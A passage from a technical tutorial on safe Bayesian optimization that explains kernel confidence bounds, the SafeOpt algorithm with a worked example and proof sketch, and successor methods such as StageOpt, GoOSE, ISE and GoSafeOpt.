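Much of the width comes from multiplying B by the full standard deviation. After one measurement in the example above, this term contributes almost 1.0 to the half-width at the measured setting, although the error there without noise can't exceed 0.1. Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, separate the uncertainty due to missing data from the uncertainty due to noise:

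$$B\sqrt{\sigma_t^2(x) - \sigma_n^2\|w(x)\|^2} \;+\; c_t\,R\,\|w(x)\|$$

The factor c_t grows with the logarithm of the number of grid points and rounds. On a continuous domain, the bound includes another small term for the gaps between grid points. For a grid of 10,000 settings, the formula roughly halves the intervals in the example.

| Method | After 1 measurement | After 25 at the same setting | Proven for inputs chosen during the run |
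|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | ±0.20 | ±0.04 | No |
| Computable β | ±1.37 | ±0.28 | Yes |
| Teutsch and colleagues | ±0.65 | ±0.14 | No |

In simulations with one to three input variables, Teutsch and colleagues obtained smaller uncertainty regions than with Abbasi-Yadkori's bound in every case. They mention safe Bayesian optimization as an application, but their proof treats the inputs as fixed, not as chosen using noisy results. SafeOpt chooses its inputs this way, so it can't simply adopt the narrower intervals and keep its guarantee.

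Part of this extra width is unavoidable. If the inputs are independent of the noise, the multiplier needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of measurements for suitable kernels. *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) proves that no multiplier growing this slowly can work for every kernel when earlier results may influence the inputs. The paper constructs a kernel and a rule for choosing inputs that, with a probability of at least 6/11, produce an error of the order of B + (R/σ_n)√γ_t standard deviations at a point fixed in advance. The computable multiplier therefore grows no faster than necessary in the worst case. It is still unknown whether the multiplier can grow more slowly for the Matérn and squared exponential kernels, which most users choose. Some algorithms without safety constraints avoid the problem by collecting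 data in batches or stages, which lets them use the narrower bounds for fixed inputs.

Other recent intervals are narrower because they have weaker guarantees. *Kernel Single-Index Bandits* (2026) gives per-point intervals that allow for inputs chosen during the run and are shorter than those derived from uniform bounds. But the result is asymptotic, and a safe learner has to rely on its intervals from the first few trials. *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (Liu and Kok, 2025) bounds the expected highest and lowest values over unseen data. This doesn't replace a uniform bound either, because an individual function can exceed the expected maximum.

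Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, avoid the norm bound by treating the unknown function as random. In each round they generate many functions that agree with the data and use the lowest and highest values at each setting as the interval. The intervals cover all settings on a finite grid together, but the guarantee applies to each round separately. To keep the total failure probability over 20 rounds below 1%, a user could allow 0.05% per round. The basic version of their theorem requires more than 200,000 generated functions for one unknown function on a grid of 1,000 settings, with a failure probability of 1% per round. The user does not have to supply B, but the guarantee depends on the real function behaving like a draw from the chosen sampling model.

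If the noise has a known hard limit, an older approach can give much narrower intervals without using probabilities. *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2021) uses convex optimization to find the lowest and highest values at x of any function consistent with the norm bound B, the noise limit and the data. In one test with B set to 1,200, the average width of the interval was 20, compared with 1,090 for a GP-based bound. Doubling B nearly doubled the GP-based width, to 2,158, but raised the optimized one only to 24. This lower sensitivity to B is a considerable advantage when B is little more than a guess.

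## Running SafeOpt step by step

SafeOpt uses confidence intervals that hold for all settings simultaneously to determine which settings are safe and which of those to try next. Stenger and colleagues call its method for finding the safe set the most popular in safe Bayesian optimization. Variants of SafeOpt follow the same loop, as Fiedler and colleagues point out, but differ in the model or in how they compute the sets.

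### The loop

SafeOpt needs a finite set D of candidate settings, a GP model, a Lipschitz constant L, a seed set S₀, the threshold h and a rule for the multiplier β. Before the first trial, each seed has the interval [h, ∞), because it is known only to be safe. Every other setting has the interval (−∞, ∞).

In each round t, the algorithm intersects the old interval of every setting with the latest one from the GP:

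$$C_t(x) = C_{t-1}(x) \cap \big[\mu_{t-1}(x) \pm \beta_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(x)\big]$$

The intersection has lower end ℓ_t(x), upper end u_t(x) and width w_t(x) = u_t(x) − ℓ_t(x). Because the intervals are intersected, a lower bound never falls, even if later readings are poor, so a setting once certified stays certified. If an intersection is empty, at least one of the intervals missed the true value. In the first round there are no data, so the intervals stay as they are and only a seed can be tried.

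The safe set comes from the lower bounds and the slope limit:

$$S_t = \bigcup_{x \in S_{t-1}} \{x' \in D : \ell_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h\}$$

SafeOpt adds a new setting x′ to the safe set if at least one safe setting x is close enough to x′ and has a high enough lower bound. The test doesn't use the GP's confidence interval at x′, which may extend far below the threshold.

The expanders are the safe settings that would pass the same test for some new setting if their true value were as high as their interval allows:

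$$G_t = \{x \in S_t : u_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h \ \text{ for some } x' \in D \setminus S_t\}$$

The maximizers are the safe settings that could still be the best one:

$$M_t = \{x \in S_t : u_t(x) \ge \max_{x' \in S_t} \ell_t(x')\}$$

A setting drops out of this set when its upper bound falls below the best lower bound, because some other safe setting is then certainly better.

SafeOpt now tries the setting with the widest interval among the expanders and maximizers:

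$$x_t = \operatorname*{argmax}_{x \in G_t \cup M_t} w_t(x)$$

SafeOpt adds the new reading to the GP and starts the next round. It never tries safe settings that belong to neither set, since measuring them could neither enlarge the safe set nor change the answer. The run can stop when the widest interval in the two sets is no wider than a chosen accuracy ε. The answer, written x̂_t, is the safe setting with the highest lower bound. The setting with the highest reading would be a worse choice, because that reading may be high only because of noise.

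Most early trials enlarge the safe set, because the widest intervals usually lie at its edge early on. The loop has no fixed schedule for switching between enlarging the set and searching for the best setting. In the drone experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues could roughly distinguish three phases. The first flights stayed close to the starting gains, the next were spread widely to enlarge the safe set, and the last formed a finer pattern around the best gains.

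### A worked example

This example uses eleven settings, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, with h = 0, L = 2 and the seed 0.5. With these values, a lower bound of ℓ at one setting certifies every setting within ℓ/2 of it.

At first SafeOpt can only try 0.5. Suppose the confidence interval at 0.5 shrinks to [0.45, 0.65]. The lower bound certifies every setting within 0.225 of 0.5, which means the settings from 0.3 to 0.7. The upper bound would certify every setting within 0.325, including 0.2 and 0.8. So 0.5 is still an expander, and further trials there might expand the safe set.

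However, the newly certified settings have wider intervals because SafeOpt hasn't measured them yet. The widest are normally at 0.3 and 0.7, the two farthest from the data. Either is an expander if its upper bound is at least 0.2, because the next setting is 0.1 away. Suppose SafeOpt picks 0.7 and returns to it until its interval is [0.5, 0.9]. (In a real run, it would probably also try 0.3 in between.) The lower bound of 0.5 now certifies settings up to 0.25 away, so 0.8 and 0.9 are safe too.

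| Latest interval | Distance certified by the lower bound | Safe set | Distance the upper bound would certify | New settings within that distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.45, 0.65] at 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.325 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| [0.50, 0.90] at 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.0 |
| [0.66, 0.74] at 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.3 to 1.0 | 0.37 | none |

In the last row, 0.7 is still a maximizer but no longer an expander. The setting 0.5 is still an expander because it could certify 0.2, but its upper bound of 0.65 is below 0.66, so it can't be the best setting and is no longer a maximizer. If more trials narrowed its interval to [0.52, 0.59], the upper bound would reach a distance of only 0.295, short of the 0.3 needed to certify 0.2. SafeOpt would then drop 0.5 from the expanders too and never try it again.

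### What the 2015 theorem guarantees

Sui and colleagues prove two statements about this loop. If their assumptions about the seeds, the noise, L and B are true and β follows the proven formula, both of the following hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$f(x_t) \ge h \ \text{ for all } t \ge 1$$

$$f(\hat{x}_t) \ge \max_{x \in \bar{R}_\varepsilon(S_0)} f(x) - \varepsilon \ \text{ for all } t \ge t^*$$

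The number t* is the smallest positive integer for which

$$\frac{t^*}{\beta_{t^*}^2\,\gamma_{t^*}} \ge \frac{C\,\big(|\bar{R}_0(S_0)|+1\big)}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad C = \frac{8}{\ln(1+\sigma_n^{-2})}$$

Here |R̄₀(S₀)| is the number of settings a learner could certify if it measured f without error. The first statement does not involve t* or ε, so a run that ends early is just as safe as one that finishes, but it has no guarantee on how good its answer is.

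The safety proof is short. With probability at least 1 − δ, all intervals contain the true function in all rounds. If x is safe and certifies x′, then

$$f(x') \ge f(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge \ell_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$$

so x′ is safe too. Since the seeds are safe, so is every setting that SafeOpt ever certifies.

To show that the algorithm also makes progress, the proof divides the run into stages during which the safe set stays the same. Berkenkamp and colleagues later published this argument in full for several safety limits. Within a stage, upper bounds fall and lower bounds rise, so settings can leave the expanders and maximizers but none can join. The widest interval among them therefore never grows. A trial at a setting with a wide interval reveals a lot of information, and the total that t trials can reveal is limited by γ_t. Adding up the squared widths of all trials gives at most Cβ_t²γ_t,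 so after N trials within one stage,

$$w_t(x_t) \le \sqrt{\frac{C\,\beta_t^2\,\gamma_t}{N}}$$

After enough trials, this is less than ε.

Now suppose some setting x′ outside the safe set is still within reach, meaning that f(x) − ε − L d(x, x′) ≥ h for some safe x. The upper bound at x is at least f(x), so x is an expander and its interval is no wider than ε. Its lower bound is then at least f(x) − ε, which certifies x′. So the safe set must grow unless it already contains all of R̄_ε(S₀). It can grow at most |R̄₀(S₀)| times, because it gains at least one setting each time and stays within R̄₀(S₀).

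In the final stage, the best safe setting is among the maximizers, so its interval is at most ε wide and its lower bound is within ε of its true value. SafeOpt returns the setting with the highest lower bound, so the true value of the returned setting is at most ε below that of the best safe setting.

### Why the number of trials is overstated

The formula for t* multiplies the number of trials needed for one stage by the largest possible number of stages. If β and γ stay the same, halving ε makes each stage four times as long. A finer grid raises the maximum number of stages, even though the machine has not changed. With two adjustable gains, halving the grid spacing gives about four times as many settings and so about four times as many possible stages.

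In the example with eleven settings, take ε = 0.1, a noise level of 0.1 and a prior variance of 1, and suppose that the whole grid is reachable. Even with β fixed at 2, which is too small for the guarantee, the formula gives more than 65,000 trials. A direct count shows that the run ends after at most 11 × 16 = 176 trials, because sixteen measurements at one setting narrow its interval to a width of 0.1, and SafeOpt doesn't pick a setting whose interval is already that narrow unless its stopping condition is met.

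Much of the gap arises because the proof allows a full set of trials for each setting that joins the safe set, as if earlier measurements were no use in later stages. In the example, the trials at 0.7 certified 0.8 and 0.9 together, and the data from 0.5 remained useful throughout. The information gain γ widens the gap further, since SafeOpt's measurements usually provide less information than γ.

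So t* mainly shows that a run will finish. On a finite grid every run finishes, because γ grows only logarithmically with the number of trials. The stopping rule is more useful to an engineer planning a real experiment. It depends on the widths of the current intervals and is easy to check in every round.

### Certifying settings without a Lipschitz constant

SafeOpt also requires choosing the constant L, and a wrong value makes the algorithm either unsafe or too cautious. The norm bound B already implies a limit on the slope, but *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) describes this worst-case limit as typically very large and prohibitive for expanding the safe set.

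The GP's own lower bound offers another way to certify a setting. Sui and colleagues suggest accepting x′ if it passes either test:

$$\max\{\ell_t(x) - L\,d(x,x'),\ \ell_t(x')\} \ge h$$

The combined rule can certify settings that the slope test would miss, because the slope test extrapolates from one safe setting at a time, while the GP uses all the measurements around x′ together. A version of the theorem still holds, but with the size of the whole grid, |D|, in place of |R̄₀(S₀)| + 1. The slope limit no longer determines how far the safe set can grow, so only the size of the grid limits the number of stages.

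Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped the slope test altogether for the drone. Their safe set contains every setting whose lower bound is at or above the threshold:

$$S_t = \{x \in D : \ell_t(x) \ge h\}$$

SafeOpt can find expanders without L by adding an imaginary measurement to the GP. For a safe setting x, this measurement is noiseless and equal to the upper bound u_t(x). The algorithm then recomputes the lower bounds of all settings outside the safe set. If any of these bounds reaches the threshold, x is an expander.

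Doing this for every safe setting takes a lot of computation, because each imaginary measurement requires a new matrix inverse. But the algorithm only needs the candidate with the widest interval. It can skip every setting whose interval is narrower than the widest maximizer's, test the others from widest to narrowest, and stop at the first expander. In the drone experiments, each round took well under a second on a regular laptop.

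This variant is still safe if the intervals hold, because any setting with a lower bound above h then has a value above h. However, Berkenkamp and colleagues say it is difficult to prove that it explores everything within reach. In the original proof, narrowing the interval at an expander to ε was enough to certify any setting within its reach. With the GP, even knowing f(x) exactly may not certify another setting x′, because the model still leaves uncertainty about f(x′) and the lower bound there may stay below h. Their version also uses the latest intervals without intersecting them with earlier ones, so poor readings can remove settings from the safe set.

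The variant also relies more on the kernel. Lower bounds high enough to pass the slope test mostly occur near measurements, where the data largely determine the interval. The GP test uses the interval at the untried setting, where the assumed length scale has much more influence. Fiedler and colleagues keep L in their own algorithms because they think an algorithm should use the extra knowledge that a known slope limit provides.

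More recently, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, replaced L d(x, x′) with the largest difference between f(x) and f(x′) that the RKHS norm and the kernel allow. The user no longer chooses the slope limit L separately but has to know the norm. The theorem has the same form as the original. They tuned two parameters of a controller for a simulated Franka Emika robot arm over 200 rounds, and no trial broke the safety limit. Their method also allows noise with frequent large errors. They have not proved that β grows slowly enough under such noise for t* to be finite, although it did in the robot-arm test.

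The Python library SafeOpt contains both the original algorithm and the adapted version used on the drone, but the guarantee of full exploration applies only to the original.

### Why the highest upper bound is not enough

A natural way to make GP-UCB safe is to choose the point with the highest upper bound within the safe set. Sui and colleagues call this Safe-UCB. Its trials are as safe as SafeOpt's, but it can get stuck.

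In the eleven-setting example, suppose the interval is [0.5, 0.6] at setting 0.5 and [0.05, 0.45] at setting 0.7, and all other safe settings have upper bounds below 0.5. Safe-UCB tries setting 0.5 because it has the highest upper bound. If the true value there is 0.55, the upper bound never falls below 0.55, so Safe-UCB keeps trying setting 0.5 forever. It never tries setting 0.7, although the true value there might be 0.4. That would be enough to certify setting 0.8, and from there perhaps setting 0.9, where the slope limit allows a value as high as 0.8.

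SafeOpt would try 0.7 next. That setting can't be the best one, but it is an expander, and its interval is four times as wide as the one at 0.5. A setting at the edge of the safe set may be worth measuring even if its own value is low, because the result can show that better settings beyond it are safe. The upper bound at the edge setting does not include this benefit. GP-UCB without a safety limit doesn't need to account for it, since it can measure the settings beyond the edge directly.

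More trials may not help. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (2019) reports a simulated problem with linear functions in which an upper-bound rule had still not certified the best setting after 50,000 rounds. The same rule worked after a phase of pure exploration. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) extends this approach to GPs. Its algorithm tries random settings from the seed set until the safe set very probably includes the best setting, then switches to the upper-bound rule.

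This design makes it possible to bound the total reward lost over the whole run, whereas the SafeOpt theorem covers only the quality of the final answer. But trials within the seed set must provide enough information about the best setting to certify it as safe. With a kernel like the drone's, where correlations vanish over short distances, trials at a single starting pair of gains could never certify a distant optimum.

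SafeOpt has the opposite weakness. According to *Transductive Active Learning*, it enlarges the safe set in all directions, even those already known to contain nothing better. In a real experiment, each trial in those directions takes time and adds wear to the machine.

### The 2015 experiments

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt, Safe-UCB and GP-UCB on one artificial problem and two real datasets. They probably also chose β heuristically, so the experiments compare the rules for choosing trials but don't test the proven guarantee.

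The artificial problem used 100 random functions on a 50 × 50 grid, and every run lasted 100 rounds. On average, SafeOpt came closer than Safe-UCB to the best reachable value. In some runs, Safe-UCB failed to expand the safe set from settings at its edge with values just above the threshold. Both methods very rarely tried an unsafe setting. The conditions were ideal because the functions came from the same kind of GP that the algorithms used as their model. The team also estimated L from the slopes of several such functions, which is impossible for a real machine with one unknown function.

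The next test used MovieLens-100k, which contains ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people. Each trial recommended a film to a user, and the recommendation was unsafe if the user had rated that film below the average of all ratings. The researchers set some users aside for testing and used the other users' ratings to describe each film by 20 numbers. They modeled a test user's ratings as a GP with a linear kernel, so films with similar numbers are closely related. The algorithms could recommend only films the user had rated, and each algorithm ran for 300 rounds.

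For one user, the seed was *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had rated five stars. SafeOpt then recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which scored above the threshold. GP-UCB chose more varied films, and its fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, scored below the threshold. Over all test users, GP-UCB made its first unsafe recommendation much sooner than SafeOpt and Safe-UCB. SafeOpt reached slightly more films than Safe-UCB. All three methods found a top-rated film quickly, which is unsurprising when ratings only run from 1 to 5, so this test is weak evidence about which method optimizes better.

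The medical data came from rats with spinal cord injuries. Sensors had recorded the activity in their leg muscles as electrodes stimulated the spinal cord. The data covered 351 stimulations with 126 electrode configurations, each described by four numbers for the positions of the positive and negative electrodes. The goal was to find the configuration with the strongest muscle response while avoiding any with a response below a threshold, since bad configurations can hinder recovery and are often painful.

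GP-UCB soon chose an unsafe configuration. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB explored a large part of the reachable set, and their choices produced a clearly higher average response than GP-UCB's. The two safe methods performed very similarly, so SafeOpt's advantage on the artificial functions hardly showed here. The test was also easier than a live experiment, because the researchers had fitted the kernel to the recorded stimulations, whereas someone starting with a new animal would have to choose it before seeing most of the data.

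## Successors to SafeOpt and when to use them

The original SafeOpt uses a single function for both performance and safety, and it compares settings on a grid. It also expands the safe set in directions that contain no better settings, and it cannot reach safe regions that unsafe ones separate from its safe seed. Later algorithms remove these limitations, but they usually require another assumption or give a weaker guarantee. All of them still need a safe seed and valid confidence intervals.

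### Several limits at once

Berkenkamp and colleagues extended SafeOpt to a performance function f and q separate safety functions g₁ to g_q, all measured in every trial. They call this version SafeOpt-MC, for "multiple constraints". If we subtract each threshold from its function, so that safe means at least 0, the safe set becomes

$$S_t = \bigcap_{i=1}^{q}\ \bigcup_{x \in S_{t-1}} \{x' \in D : \ell_t^i(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge 0\}$$

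A new setting needs a certificate for every limit, but the certificates can come from different safe settings. Suppose L = 2 and an untried setting is 0.2 away from each of two safe settings, A and B. A certificate then requires a value of at least 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. If g₁ is 0.5 at A and 0.1 at B, while g₂ is 0.1 at A and 0.5 at B, then A certifies the new setting for g₁ and B certifies it for g₂. SafeOpt-MC therefore counts a safe setting as an expander if it could help certify a new setting for at least one limit. The maximizers depend only on f.

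The next trial is the expander or maximizer with the widest interval for any of the functions. This rule compares quantities in different units, such as a tracking error in metres and a rotation speed in radians per second, so the function with the largest numbers can dominate the choice. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest rescaling the data or the intervals.

Both parts of the SafeOpt theorem carry over, and the safety part now covers all limits in all trials. The bound on the number of trials grows because each trial adds q + 1 measurements to the information gain. B must also bound the joint norm of all the functions. If the functions are uncorrelated under the kernel, their squared norms add, so four functions with a norm of 10 each require B = 20. An engineer can avoid this by fitting a separate GP to each function and dividing δ among the GPs, which raises β only slightly because β depends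 on δ through a logarithm.

### Conditions that change between trials

SafeOpt-MC also handles changing conditions, which Berkenkamp and colleagues call contexts, such as a drone's battery level or speed. They multiply the kernel over settings by a kernel over contexts, so the result of one trial affects the prediction for another only if their settings and contexts are both similar.

In the earlier table for the drone's kernel, a kernel value of 0.72 was just enough for a reading of 2 at the seed to certify another setting. The same reading certifies the seed itself in a new context if the context kernel is at least about 0.72. When the context kernel is close to that minimum, the reading certifies hardly any other settings in the new context, because a setting 0.03 away has a combined kernel value of only about 0.52.

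The safety guarantee holds for all contexts jointly. If no setting is certified as safe for the current context, the algorithm has to stop and request input from an expert. For each context, SafeOpt-MC finds a nearly optimal setting once that context has occurred often enough. The proven bound on the number of trials needed is pessimistic because it ignores what the algorithm learns from other contexts.

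A newer method, *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, applies a related idea to mobile networks. It combines data from several tuning tasks and needs fewer trials than SafeOpt-MC early in a run. How many trials it saves depends on how similar the tasks really are. Safety depends on this too, because data from one task can help certify a setting as safe in another.

### Expanding first and optimizing later

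*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) introduces StageOpt, an algorithm that splits the run into two stages. It first tries only expanders, choosing the one with the widest confidence interval for a safety function. When all these intervals are narrower than ε, it switches to ordinary GP-UCB within the safe set.

This avoids comparing uncertainty about safety with uncertainty about performance, and it means the first stage does not have to measure performance. In a clinical trial, for example, doctors could begin by asking only whether a stimulation is comfortable. The second stage can use any standard optimizer, including one that learns from a patient's preference between two treatments.

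The first stage keeps SafeOpt's safety guarantee and a bound of the same form on the number of trials. A separate theorem bounds the length of the second stage. However, the published definition of an expander is too strict when there are several limits, because it requires a single safe setting to certify a new one for every limit. In the example with A and B, suppose all intervals have narrowed to ±0.25. The upper bound for g₂ at A is then 0.35, which is too low for A to count as an expander for the new setting. But A has not yet certified that setting for g₁, because its lower bound for g₁ is only 0.25. The same happens at B with the functions reversed, so StageOpt may stop measuring both too early. The definition in SafeOpt-MC avoids this problem.

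Sui and colleagues compared StageOpt with SafeOpt on random functions over a 25 × 25 grid. They used 30 combinations of performance and safety functions per scenario, ten seeds per combination and 100 trials per run. StageOpt ended its first stage when the safe set had not grown for ten trials, or after 80 trials at the latest. During the first 40 trials, the two algorithms enlarged the safe set at a similar rate. After that, StageOpt enlarged it at least as fast as SafeOpt and found a good setting sooner. With a single safety function, the two performed about equally well.

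The safety functions in these tests varied only a tenth as much as the performance function. Unless SafeOpt's intervals were rescaled, uncertainty about performance would have dominated its choices, giving StageOpt an advantage. However, if a short experiment uses up its budget during StageOpt's first stage, the algorithm will have hardly searched for the best setting.

### Certifying only what an optimizer proposes

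StageOpt still maps the whole reachable region, including parts that cannot contain the best setting. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, instead let an ordinary optimizer choose a goal and then explore only as far as that goal requires. Their algorithm, GoOSE, maintains the usual safe set and a larger, optimistic set of settings that might still turn out to be safe. One step of the optimistic set is

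$$O_t(S) = \{x \in D : u_t(z) - L\,d(z,x) - \varepsilon \ge h \ \text{ for some } z \in S\}$$

and GoOSE repeats the step until the set stops growing. Each round then works as follows:

1. An optimizer such as GP-UCB proposes a setting from the optimistic set.
2. If the setting is already in the safe set, GoOSE tries it.
3. Otherwise, GoOSE measures safe settings that could help certify the proposal, or certify intermediate settings on the way to it.
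4. This continues until the proposal enters the safe set or drops out of the optimistic set. In the latter case, the optimizer has to propose something else.

In the earlier example with eleven settings, SafeOpt had narrowed the interval at 0.7 to [0.66, 0.74] but kept 0.5 as an expander because it might certify 0.2. Suppose the model's upper bound at 0.2 is 0.6. GP-UCB would never propose 0.2, so GoOSE would not use trials to certify it. If the upper bound were 1.2, GP-UCB might well propose 0.2, and GoOSE would then need much the same work as SafeOpt.

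GoOSE is safe with probability at least 1 − δ for any optimizer and any order of exploration. In the worst case, it needs about as many safety measurements as SafeOpt. Apart from those measurements, an optimizer whose choices depend only on the data behaves as it would if given the reachable safe region from the start, so its guarantees still hold there. The proof uses the distance defined by the kernel, so B is the slope limit and L doesn't have to be chosen separately.

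Turchetta and colleagues tested GoOSE with GP-UCB on 40 random functions of one variable and ten of two variables, using β = 3. The average shortfall from the best reachable value fell faster with GoOSE than with SafeOpt or StageOpt. The advantage was larger with two variables, where the edge of the safe set contains many more points that don't matter for the optimum. Ten functions are a small sample, but the result is consistent with how the algorithm works. GoOSE also applies to systems that move from state to state.

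### A bound on the total loss

SafeOpt, StageOpt and GoOSE can all spend many trials on poor settings while they explore. If every trial has a cost, as in a factory that sells what it makes during the experiment, the total loss matters too. Amani and colleagues bound this total for the two-phase algorithm described earlier, SGP-UCB, whose random phase in the seed set lasts T′ rounds. After T rounds, the total shortfall is at most

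$$r_{\max}\,T' + \beta_T\sqrt{C\,T\,\gamma_T}$$

where r_max is the largest difference between two values of f that is at all likely, and C is the constant from the SafeOpt theorem. The proof assumes that the performance and safety functions are random draws from known GPs.

For a linear safety function, certifying the best setting after the random phase requires roughly

$$T' \ge \frac{8\,\sigma_n^2\,\beta_T^2}{\lambda\,\varepsilon^2}$$

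Here λ is the average squared component of the seeds along the direction in which they extend least. For example, if the four seeds are (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), the noise level is 0.1, ε = 0.1 and β = 4, then λ is 0.5 and the first phase takes 256 trials. If the seeds instead lie 0.1 from the origin along the same axes, λ falls to 0.005 and the first phase takes 25,600 trials.

With a suitable seed set, the target is the best setting whose safety value is at least h + ε, even if unsafe settings separate it from the seed. For example, if the safety function is known to be a parabola in one input, measurements at three seeds on one side of a dip can determine the whole curve and certify settings on the other side as safe. A kernel that allows more complicated functions requires far more seeds. With a squared exponential kernel and d inputs, the number needed in the proof grows like (d + ln(T/ε))^d.

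Amani and colleagues compared the algorithms over 500 rounds on 100 random settings in a disc, with 30 repetitions. SGP-UCB did poorly with a small seed set. StageOpt did better on average with a medium-sized seed set, and SGP-UCB did better only with a large one. SGP-UCB therefore suits a process that already has a wide range of approved settings.

### Searching without a grid or a set of expanders

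A grid limits precision and soon becomes unmanageable as inputs are added. Expanders are also a crude guide, since a setting either counts or doesn't, regardless of how much its measurement is likely to reveal. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, replaced both with a direct measure of what a trial would teach. If p is the model's probability that a setting z is safe, the uncertainty about its safety is the entropy

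$$H_t(z) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

This is largest, about 0.69, when p is one half, and it approaches zero as the answer becomes clear. The algorithm, called ISE, considers a trial at x and calculates how much it would reduce this entropy on average over all possible readings y:

$$I_t(x;z) = H_t(z) - \mathbb{E}_y\big[H_{t+1}(z)\,\big|\,y \text{ measured at } x\big]$$

It tries the safe setting x that gives the largest value of I over all z in the domain. Approximating the entropy gives a simple formula for I, so a standard optimizer can search a continuous range. That search has twice as many variables as there are parameters to tune, because it finds x and z together.

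Unlike SafeOpt's rule, ISE's takes measurement noise into account. Suppose z has an even chance of being safe, the model's standard deviation at x is 1, and the correlation between the values at x and z is 0.9. The approximate gain is 0.37 with a noise level of 0.1 but only 0.15 with a noise level of 1, although the current interval at x is equally wide in both cases. ISE is therefore most useful when some settings give much noisier readings than others.

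ISE certifies settings with the GP's lower confidence bound and needs no Lipschitz constant. Its safety depends on the GP's confidence intervals being valid. Its original exploration guarantee was weaker than SafeOpt's. It guarantees that if the safe set stops growing, the uncertainty everywhere inside it eventually falls below any chosen level, but it does not guarantee how large the safe set will be by then.

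Bottero and colleagues ran ISE and StageOpt for 100 rounds on 100 random functions of two variables. ISE certified at least as large a share of the domain as StageOpt did with the best of several values of the Lipschitz constant L. But ISE did only about as well as a simpler method that finds expanders by adding imaginary measurements to the GP, as Berkenkamp and colleagues had done for the drone. Much of the benefit may therefore come from dropping L. In another test, StageOpt slowed down when L was either too high or too low. If L is too high, there may be no expanders near the threshold, and if it is too low, almost every safe setting counts as one.

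ISE only explores, so Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) added a search for the best setting in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*. Their algorithm, ISE-BO, also calculates how much a trial would reveal about the highest safe value, and tries the setting that scores best on either this measure or ISE's exploration measure. They proved that on a finite grid the method eventually certifies everything that any GP with valid intervals could certify step by step from the seed, once it knows the safe settings to within ε. It also becomes arbitrarily certain about the best of these settings. The proof uses a simplified version of the search criterion and does not extend to continuous domains, which are the main reason for using the method.

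On 50 random test problems with two variables, ISE-BO and SafeOpt performed about equally well over 100 rounds. ISE-BO did better in tests with four and six variables in which the noise was stronger in one half of the domain. Performance alone would hardly justify switching from SafeOpt if the noise is uniform across the domain and a grid is computationally feasible.

*Efficient sample selection for safe learning* (Zagorowska, Balta and colleagues, 2022) is for someone who wants to keep SafeOpt's rule but not its grid. It rewrites the search for the next trial as a series of continuous optimization problems, solved by pattern search, which tests a few points around the current one and halves the distance when none is better. The solver may miss the most informative setting, but this only slows learning and does not affect safety, as long as the chosen setting's lower bounds meet the thresholds.

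### Reaching a separate safe region

SafeOpt can't reach safe regions that are separated from its starting region by unsafe settings, because it has to certify each setting before trying it. GoSafe and its successor GoSafeOpt can reach them because they try settings that may be unsafe, monitoring the system during each trial and switching to a known safe controller if necessary.

GoSafe has to explore combinations of settings and states on a coarse grid, which is impractical for systems with more than about three state variables. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) removed that grid. Its algorithm first runs SafeOpt around the seed. During each safe trial with setting x_j, it records every measured state s_j. If the system's future depends only on its current state and the controller, then x_j must also be safe when it takes over in state s_j, however the system got there.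 Each safe trial therefore supplies many backup policies.

When the region around the seed offers nothing more, GoSafeOpt tries the most uncertain setting outside the safe set. At each measured state s, it lets the trial continue only if some recorded pair satisfies

$$\ell_t(x_j) \ge L_s\big(\|s-s_j\| + \Xi\big)$$

for every safety limit. Here ℓ_t(x_j) is the certified margin of the backup, and Ξ is the farthest the state can move before the next measurement under any action. L_s limits how much the backup's worst margin can change if it starts from a slightly different state. The condition ensures that the backup will still work at the next measurement, even if the system moves in the worst direction until then. If the condition fails, GoSafeOpt switches immediately, which is still safe because the condition held one measurement earlier.

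For example, suppose the state is just a position, the backup's margin is 0.10 m, L_s is 2 and Ξ is 0.01 m. The trial may continue only while the system is within 0.04 m of a recorded state. If it finishes without a switch to the backup, the new setting is safe, and GoSafeOpt starts exploring around it as if it were another seed. If the backup takes over, the algorithm puts the setting aside and reconsiders it when more backups are available.

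This requires much more knowledge than SafeOpt does:

- Sensors must measure the full state at short intervals, and the controller must be able to change during a trial.
- The user must know Ξ and L_s. L_s can be large if small differences in the starting state grow quickly.
- Each limit must apply to the worst moment of a trial. A limit on total energy use would not work, because the part before the switch and the part after it could each stay below the limit while their sum exceeds it.
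- The system must behave in the same way each time it starts from the same state. On the drone, where starting positions varied, one successful trial would not prove that the next would also succeed.

Under these assumptions, every trial is safe with high probability, including trials in which a backup takes over. GoSafeOpt also comes within ε of the global optimum if its safe set eventually includes a setting from which the optimum is reachable. To enter a separate region, the algorithm must find a setting there that keeps the robot close enough to recorded states for a whole trial. A safe controller that moves the robot along a completely different path would trigger the backup every time, so the algorithm might never discover its region.

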